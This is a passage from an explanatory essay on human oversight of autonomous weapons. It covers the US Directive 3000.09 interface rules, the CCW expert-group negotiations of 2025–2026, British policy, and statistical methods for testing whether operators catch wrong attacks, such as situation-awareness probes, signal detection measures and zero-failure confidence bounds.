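Feedback is traceable if someone can follow it back to its source, such as the launcher that reported "stopped" and the time of the report. Transparent feedback seems to mean feedback the operator can see and use during the attack. But the 2023 glossary does not define "transparent", so a contractor could claim that a green light marked "system normal" is transparent feedback. Traceability still appears elsewhere in the directive, among the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

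The new example about who performs which action is probably the bigger improvement. It would be hard to meet with a screen that shows only "AUTO".

The directive also defines failure to include "faulty human-machine interaction". It is therefore a failure if an operator misreads the mode and lets a wrong attack proceed, even if every component worked. But under the same definition, minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging targets, so a test that follows it has to count the right attacks that operators stop as well as the wrong ones they allow.

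Before the military fields an autonomous weapon, three senior officials must verify that its interface meets the three rules, and that the interface, doctrine and training together have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. Many air defences are exempt because the review does not cover operator-supervised weapons that protect manned sites or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks by targeting equipment, not people. The invented post would probably be exempt too. Its designers would still have to follow the interface rules and test the system, but the three officials would not check the result. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

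The exemption has a practical reason, since armed forces have used such defences for decades and can't wait for a committee to decide during a missile attack. But these weapons, which include Patriot, also leave operators the least time.

### From "readily understandable" to "can be understood"

The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In 2019 the convention's expert group listed "readily understandable human-machine interfaces and controls" among measures that can reduce the risks, alongside testing, legal reviews and training. The group's 11 guiding principles from the same year don't mention interfaces. Under those principles, the quality and extent of human-machine interaction depend on the weapon and the circumstances. In 2021 the group could not agree on substantive conclusions,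 so it took the matter no further.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, recommended that states provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", guidance, and training in what the autonomous functions can and can't do. It also recommended realistic simulations of use and measures to prevent automation bias "as much as possible". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the paragraph on interfaces and training because it would help users understand how the weapon functions. However, the paragraph used the word "should" and, unlike the American directive, didn't specify who had to understand the interface.

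A draft of July 2026 went further and required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that these requirements put into practice the existing legal ban on attacks whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Mexico's delegate called such terms an understandable foundation for human control and accountability.

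Other delegations objected that the terms were not established in the law of war and had no shared meaning. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, acknowledged this on 3 September and tried to keep the terms by clarifying them, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The report the group adopted the next day contains none of the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but the Red Cross paper confirms that the July draft included the terms.

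The objection has some merit, because "explainable" could refer to a heat map, a paragraph from a language model or a printout of every calculation, and an operator would learn very different things from each. But the group could have defined the word instead of deleting it. The deletion leaves states with no common starting point for writing a test.

In den Bosch made another change that matters more for testing. The December draft had called on states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. He told delegates that understanding is hard to ensure, and rewrote the text to require that these things can be understood. A state can test whether its operators understand a weapon, but under the new wording it could claim to comply by providing a good manual, even if no operator on duty had learned its contents.

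The following week, In den Bosch presented the adopted report at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and described measures to reduce risk, all based on the requirement that the weapons' use and effects can be understood. He also mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability, the heading that had included the interface clause in December, but did not mention interfaces.

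The convention's review conference then ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on firm rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, but the convention works by consensus, so any member could block them. Interface designers will therefore face no new requirements before 2028 unless their own governments impose them.

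### A treaty or national standards?

Most states in these talks accept that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether international law should specify how much. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries support binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. Other counts measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in September that backed moving to negotiations, and 163 states supported an October General Assembly resolution calling for negotiating an instrument.

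Austria told the United Nations meeting in September that without common rules, many national interpretations could undermine existing law. It also doubted that another round of discussion would resolve what ten years had not. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. These objects stay military, whereas a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry children by the afternoon. This limit would also make the operator's job easier, because a correct classification would less often leave open whether to attack.

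Russia told the same September meeting that existing law applies in full and that it had seen no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepts human control but wants each state to choose the form. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase. It also insisted that nothing in the text obliges states to share source code or training data. The American directive takes a similar approach by requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon interprets for each weapon.

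Supporters of national standards fairly point out that weapons differ. A rule that suits a drone searching a town for an hour would disable a system that has 0.4 seconds to stop a grenade. This is a stronger argument against one fixed level of control than against a common duty to test, because states could agree to measure whether operators understand a weapon and still set different pass marks for different weapons. Türkiye's concern about source code would not prevent such tests, since testers don't need to see the code to count how many faults operators catch.

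The September draft discussed in Geneva replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment", which could suggest that something other than a person exercises the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the surrounding text made clear that people are in control.

### British policy

British policy permits weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in them. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. In the second case, an operator might choose the area, the period and the type of target, and the weapon would choose which vehicle to hit.

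The same paper requires relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and makes the means of achieving this an explicit part of system design. This helps an interface designer more than a general call for human control, because she can cite it when asking early in a project for the data the display depends on. The ministry's directive on dependable AI, *JSP 936* (2024), assigns responsibilities for applying the principles. The people who develop and approve a particular weapon still decide what "appropriate" means for it.

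British ministers have maintained that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. How much this rules out depends on how "autonomous" is defined. Military doctrine from 2017 used the word only for systems that can understand a commander's higher-level intent, which hardly any existing weapon can do. A House of Lords committee recommended in *Proceed with Caution* (2023) that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapon systems, but the government declined.

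The dispute over letting systems choose targets is therefore partly the dispute described earlier about whether people can judge an attack well enough before the weapon has found its target. When people set limits in advance, they do most of their work on the screen they use before activation. That screen should show what else in the area matches the chosen target type.

At the September talks, Britain welcomed the expert group's report and wanted further work to stay within the convention. It asked for text that was legally and operationally sound. It also thought that other forums, including technical ones, would have to work out what the principles meant. Developing a common method for testing operators would be a suitable task for those forums.

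### Turning "readily understandable" into a pass mark

The American phrase leaves at least four things open. "Trained" could mean two weeks or two years of training. "Readily" could mean within two seconds or after reading three menus. "Understandable" could refer to the symbols or to the weapon's behaviour. The phrase also doesn't specify how many operators must understand, or how often.

The directive assigns Pentagon officials to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI, and for applying the ethical principles to the parts that do. For the invented post, such requirements might look like this:

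| What the supervisor must know | Test | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts next | She names the tracks that the system will attack unless she stops it | 98% correct within 3 seconds |
| Whether a command worked | A launcher ignores "hold fire" | Noticed before launch in 95% of cases |
| What the system will do | She predicts its actions over the next 30 seconds | 90% of launches and 90% of non-launches |
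| Whether a label is wrong | The system labels an airliner "hostile" | Attack stopped in time in 90% of cases |
| Whether a label is right | A real missile approaches | Attack wrongly stopped in at most 5% of cases |

Suppose the post's system is likely to propose attacks on 50 harmless aircraft during a year of war. If the supervisor stops 90% of them, the system attacks five aircraft. If she stops 98%, it attacks one. A government that can't accept five such attacks has to reject the 90% mark, even if no display achieves better. It would then have to change the mode, restrict where the system may operate, or not use it. These figures are invented, and a real programme should work out its own from the harm that mistaken attacks would cause.

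An average can also hide a weak operator. If 11 of 12 operators catch 98% of the faults and one catches 60%, the group averages almost 95%. But only one operator is on duty at a time, so the catch rate during the weakest operator's shifts is 60%. The requirement should set a minimum for each operator as well as for the group.

A contractor whose display fails the test may get around it by proposing another month of training and passing with better-prepared operators. That is legitimate if units will receive the extra month, but promised training can easily fail to appear, as Patriot crews' courses show. Testers should use people who have had the training the army has paid for.

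### Pausing the simulation

Endsley's best-known method for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Testers stop a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blank the screens, and ask questions about what was happening. They then compare her answers with the simulator's records. At the post, the questions might be:

1. Which tracks are climbing? (perception)
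2. Which hostile labels rest on only one sensor? (understanding)
3. Which track will the system fire at first, and where will the interceptor meet it? (projection)

Endsley reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) that pauses of up to two minutes did not noticeably affect pilots' performance, and that people could still answer questions five or six minutes after a pause began. The main objection is that the method tests memory. A supervisor who can look up an altitude in one second may have no reason to remember it, and would fail a question she could have answered with the screen on.

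Francis Durso and colleagues developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, in which testers ask questions while the simulation continues and the display stays visible, and measure how long the operator takes to answer. This gives the operator credit for knowing where to look, but the questions add to her workload and may draw her attention to something she had missed. Endsley (2021) compared research on both methods and found that pausing the simulation to ask questions detected differences in awareness more reliably. Endsley invented the pausing method and could be expected to favor it, but she drew on many studies by other people.

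It makes sense to test a weapon's operators both with blank screens and with the display on. Testers can blank the screens to ask about the mode, which an operator ought to know without looking. They can leave the display on to ask about the evidence for a label, which she only needs to find in time.

Operators' ratings of their own awareness are a poor substitute for testing it. The information coordinator on the USS Vincennes was sure that the airliner he was watching was an F-14, so he would presumably have rated his own awareness highly.

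### Predicting the system's next action

An operator can know where everything is and still be wrong about what the weapon will do. Testers can check for this by pausing a simulation before the system acts and asking the operator to predict its action. They should include cases in which the system would act differently from a person, such as when it fires at a balloon that it has labelled a helicopter.

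Testers should report operators' accuracy separately for tracks the system fires at and tracks it doesn't, as in the table of pass marks, because most tracks don't lead to an attack. If the system fires at 10 of 100 tracks, an operator who always answers "it won't fire" is right 90% of the time but has predicted none of the launches.

An operator who can predict what the system will do may still supervise it poorly, because she also has to judge whether the system is right. For example, she may correctly predict that it will fire at an aircraft but fail to notice that the aircraft is an airliner.

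### Catching wrong attacks without stopping right ones

Researchers use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell two things apart from how willing they are to give one answer. Let H be the share of wrong attacks that the operator stops and F the share of right attacks that she stops by mistake. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A larger d′ means that she distinguishes wrong attacks from right ones better. A larger c means that she is more reluctant to stop any attack.

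Suppose a manufacturer tests a new display for the post and gets these results:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks stopped (H) | 60% | 80% |
| Right attacks stopped (F) | 10% | 25% |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Reluctance to stop an attack (c) | 0.51 | −0.08 |

The new display has made operators readier to press "hold", perhaps because it uses more red, but it has hardly changed d′, their ability to tell wrong attacks from right ones. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that operators now stop a third more wrong attacks, though the army might get the same effect from the old display by telling operators to be more cautious. Some of the transparency experiments described earlier had the reverse problem, with people becoming more inclined to accept the software's advice.

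A change in caution can still be worthwhile. Stopping 25% of correct attacks may be acceptable when the target is a vehicle that threatens nobody, but it could be disastrous in missile defence. The choice belongs to the commander, who should know that the display has influenced it.

### Time and workload

Noticing a fault after the missile has launched is of little use, so testers also measure how long operators take to detect planted faults. It is better to report how many operators detected the fault in the time available than to average the detection times, because the average leaves out operators who never noticed it. For example, if four of five supervisors notice a fault after 4, 6, 9 and 11 seconds and the fifth never does, the average is 7.5 seconds. If they had 10 seconds, three of the five noticed in time.

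Tests should measure the time from when the evidence first appears on the screen to when the operator gives the correct command, and separately record when she first looks at the track. If she looks after 2 seconds but acts after 20, the alert got her attention but the explanation was probably ineffective.

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland introduced in 1988. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, usually on scales from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare the six factors in pairs to show which contributed most to their workload, and the testers use those comparisons to weight the ratings.

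No particular workload score marks the point where a weapon becomes unsafe to supervise. Rebecca Grier's *How High Is High?* (2015) collects more than 1,000 published scores, which lets testers see whether a result is high compared with other work, but this comparison does not set a safety standard. A low score can even be a bad sign, because a supervisor who accepts every recommendation will find the job easy.

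Testers can avoid relying on the operator's memory after a session by asking for a single workload rating every few minutes, or by giving her a small extra task, such as acknowledging routine radio calls, and recording when she falls behind. Workload scores are most useful for explaining other results. If operators miss faults when their score is 85 but catch them when it is 50, adding a second supervisor may help the army more than changing the screen.

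### A sound trial

A trial of the post's interface should use supervisors from ordinary units, with ordinary training, in sessions as long as their shifts. The sessions should also include the other demands of the job, such as radio calls, changing orders and a colleague who interrupts with questions at busy moments. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, so a separate team should try to deceive the operators and the software, for example by flying a drone along an airliner's route.

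The testers plant errors of different kinds:

- an airliner with a hostile label
- two aircraft merged into one track
- a building record that is years out of date
- a mode that changes while the operator is busy
- a launcher that receives "hold" and doesn't stop.

They also include plenty of correct attacks, or an operator could get a perfect score by stopping everything.

Operators' test results depend on how often the planted errors appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Operators who meet a planted error every five minutes will look harder than they would during a quiet month, so their test results will be too good. But if only one track in 100 contains an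 error, a test with 60 errors needs 6,000 tracks. At 30 tracks an hour, that is 200 hours in the simulator, or nearly 17 hours for each of 12 operators.

Testers can compare displays in short sessions with many errors, then measure how operators perform with the better one in a smaller number of long, quiet sessions. They should use only the long sessions to estimate how often operators will miss errors in service.

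A new display should be tested against the existing one. Each operator should use both, with half starting on each, so that practice doesn't favour either display. The scenarios should be equally hard but not identical, because people remember tricks they have already seen. Running the same scenarios without an operator is also useful. If the software alone makes ten wrong attacks and the supervised system makes nine, the supervisor is contributing very little, even if she likes the interface.

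The testers should write down the pass marks and the rules for excluding a session before they start. Otherwise someone will find a reason to exclude the worst operator's results. The testers should report to an office that isn't responsible for meeting the delivery date, for the same reason that designers need a formal right to object.

### What 60 perfect trials can prove

Suppose the testers plant 60 errors and the operators catch them all. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If operators miss a proportion p of such errors, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which

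(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

With n = 60, p is 0.049, so operators with a perfect record in 60 trials could still miss about one error in 20. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates p.

| Errors planted | Errors missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

These figures assume that trials are independent, which is rarely true in practice. If 12 operators each face five errors, a careful operator tends to catch all five, while a careless one may miss several, so each person's results are correlated. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the 60 trials are equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the highest plausible miss rate rises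 to about 10%. In the extreme case, where each operator catches either everything or nothing, there are only 12 independent results and the highest plausible miss rate is 22%.

The 60 errors must also represent the errors that operators will meet. If all 60 are mislabelled airliners, the result does not show how often operators would miss merged tracks. To show a miss rate below 5% for each of the five kinds of error listed above, a programme needs about 60 independent trials of each, or 300 in total.

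Comparing displays takes many trials too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between miss rates p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, testers need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

errors for each display. If a new display halves the miss rate from 20% to 10%, n is 196. Letting each operator use both displays can reduce the number, but repeated trials with the same few people can raise it again. The US Navy's eight teams in 1996 were enough to show some benefits of its decision aid, but far too few to establish how often its users would miss a rare error.

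No army is likely to prove a miss rate of 0.1% this way. At one error per 100 tracks and 30 tracks an hour, it would take almost 10,000 hours to see 2,995 errors. If a weapon is safe only when its operators catch 999 of every 1,000 errors, its developers should assume they can't show that it is safe. They would do better to reduce the number of wrong attacks the software proposes, or to limit the weapon to places where nothing harmless resembles its targets.

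### What governments have published

Hardly any of this information is public for weapons in service. The Pentagon's test office publishes annual summaries, some of which discuss operators. In its report for 2013, the office judged that Patriot training was still inadequate to prepare operators for complex engagements, a problem it had also seen in tests of earlier software versions. This finding supports Hawley's criticism, and the office has no stake in his argument. But such a summary can't show how many wrong attacks the crews allowed, what was on their screens, or whether a different display would have helped.

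The more detailed evidence comes mostly from laboratories, from students choosing between uncrewed vehicles, or from prototypes that never controlled a weapon. No public test appears to report how often trained crews of a fielded autonomous weapon stop its mistakes, along with the number of planted errors and operators tested. Some armed forces may have such figures, but outsiders can't tell whether they exist or, if they do, whether they are good.

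Secrecy has a legitimate purpose here, because if an enemy learned that operators miss 40% of merged tracks, it would fly its aircraft closer together. But an army could publish how many operators it tested, how many errors it planted, and how often overall the operators allowed wrong attacks and stopped right ones, without revealing which errors fooled them most often. It could let allied governments or cleared inspectors see the rest.

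Independent testing also needs staff, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The office approves test plans for the largest programmes and, under Directive 3000.09, sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons. It will probably have to rely more on results from the services that want the weapons. Those services can still run good trials, but fewer outsiders will be able to notice when a trial includes six planted errors instead of 60.
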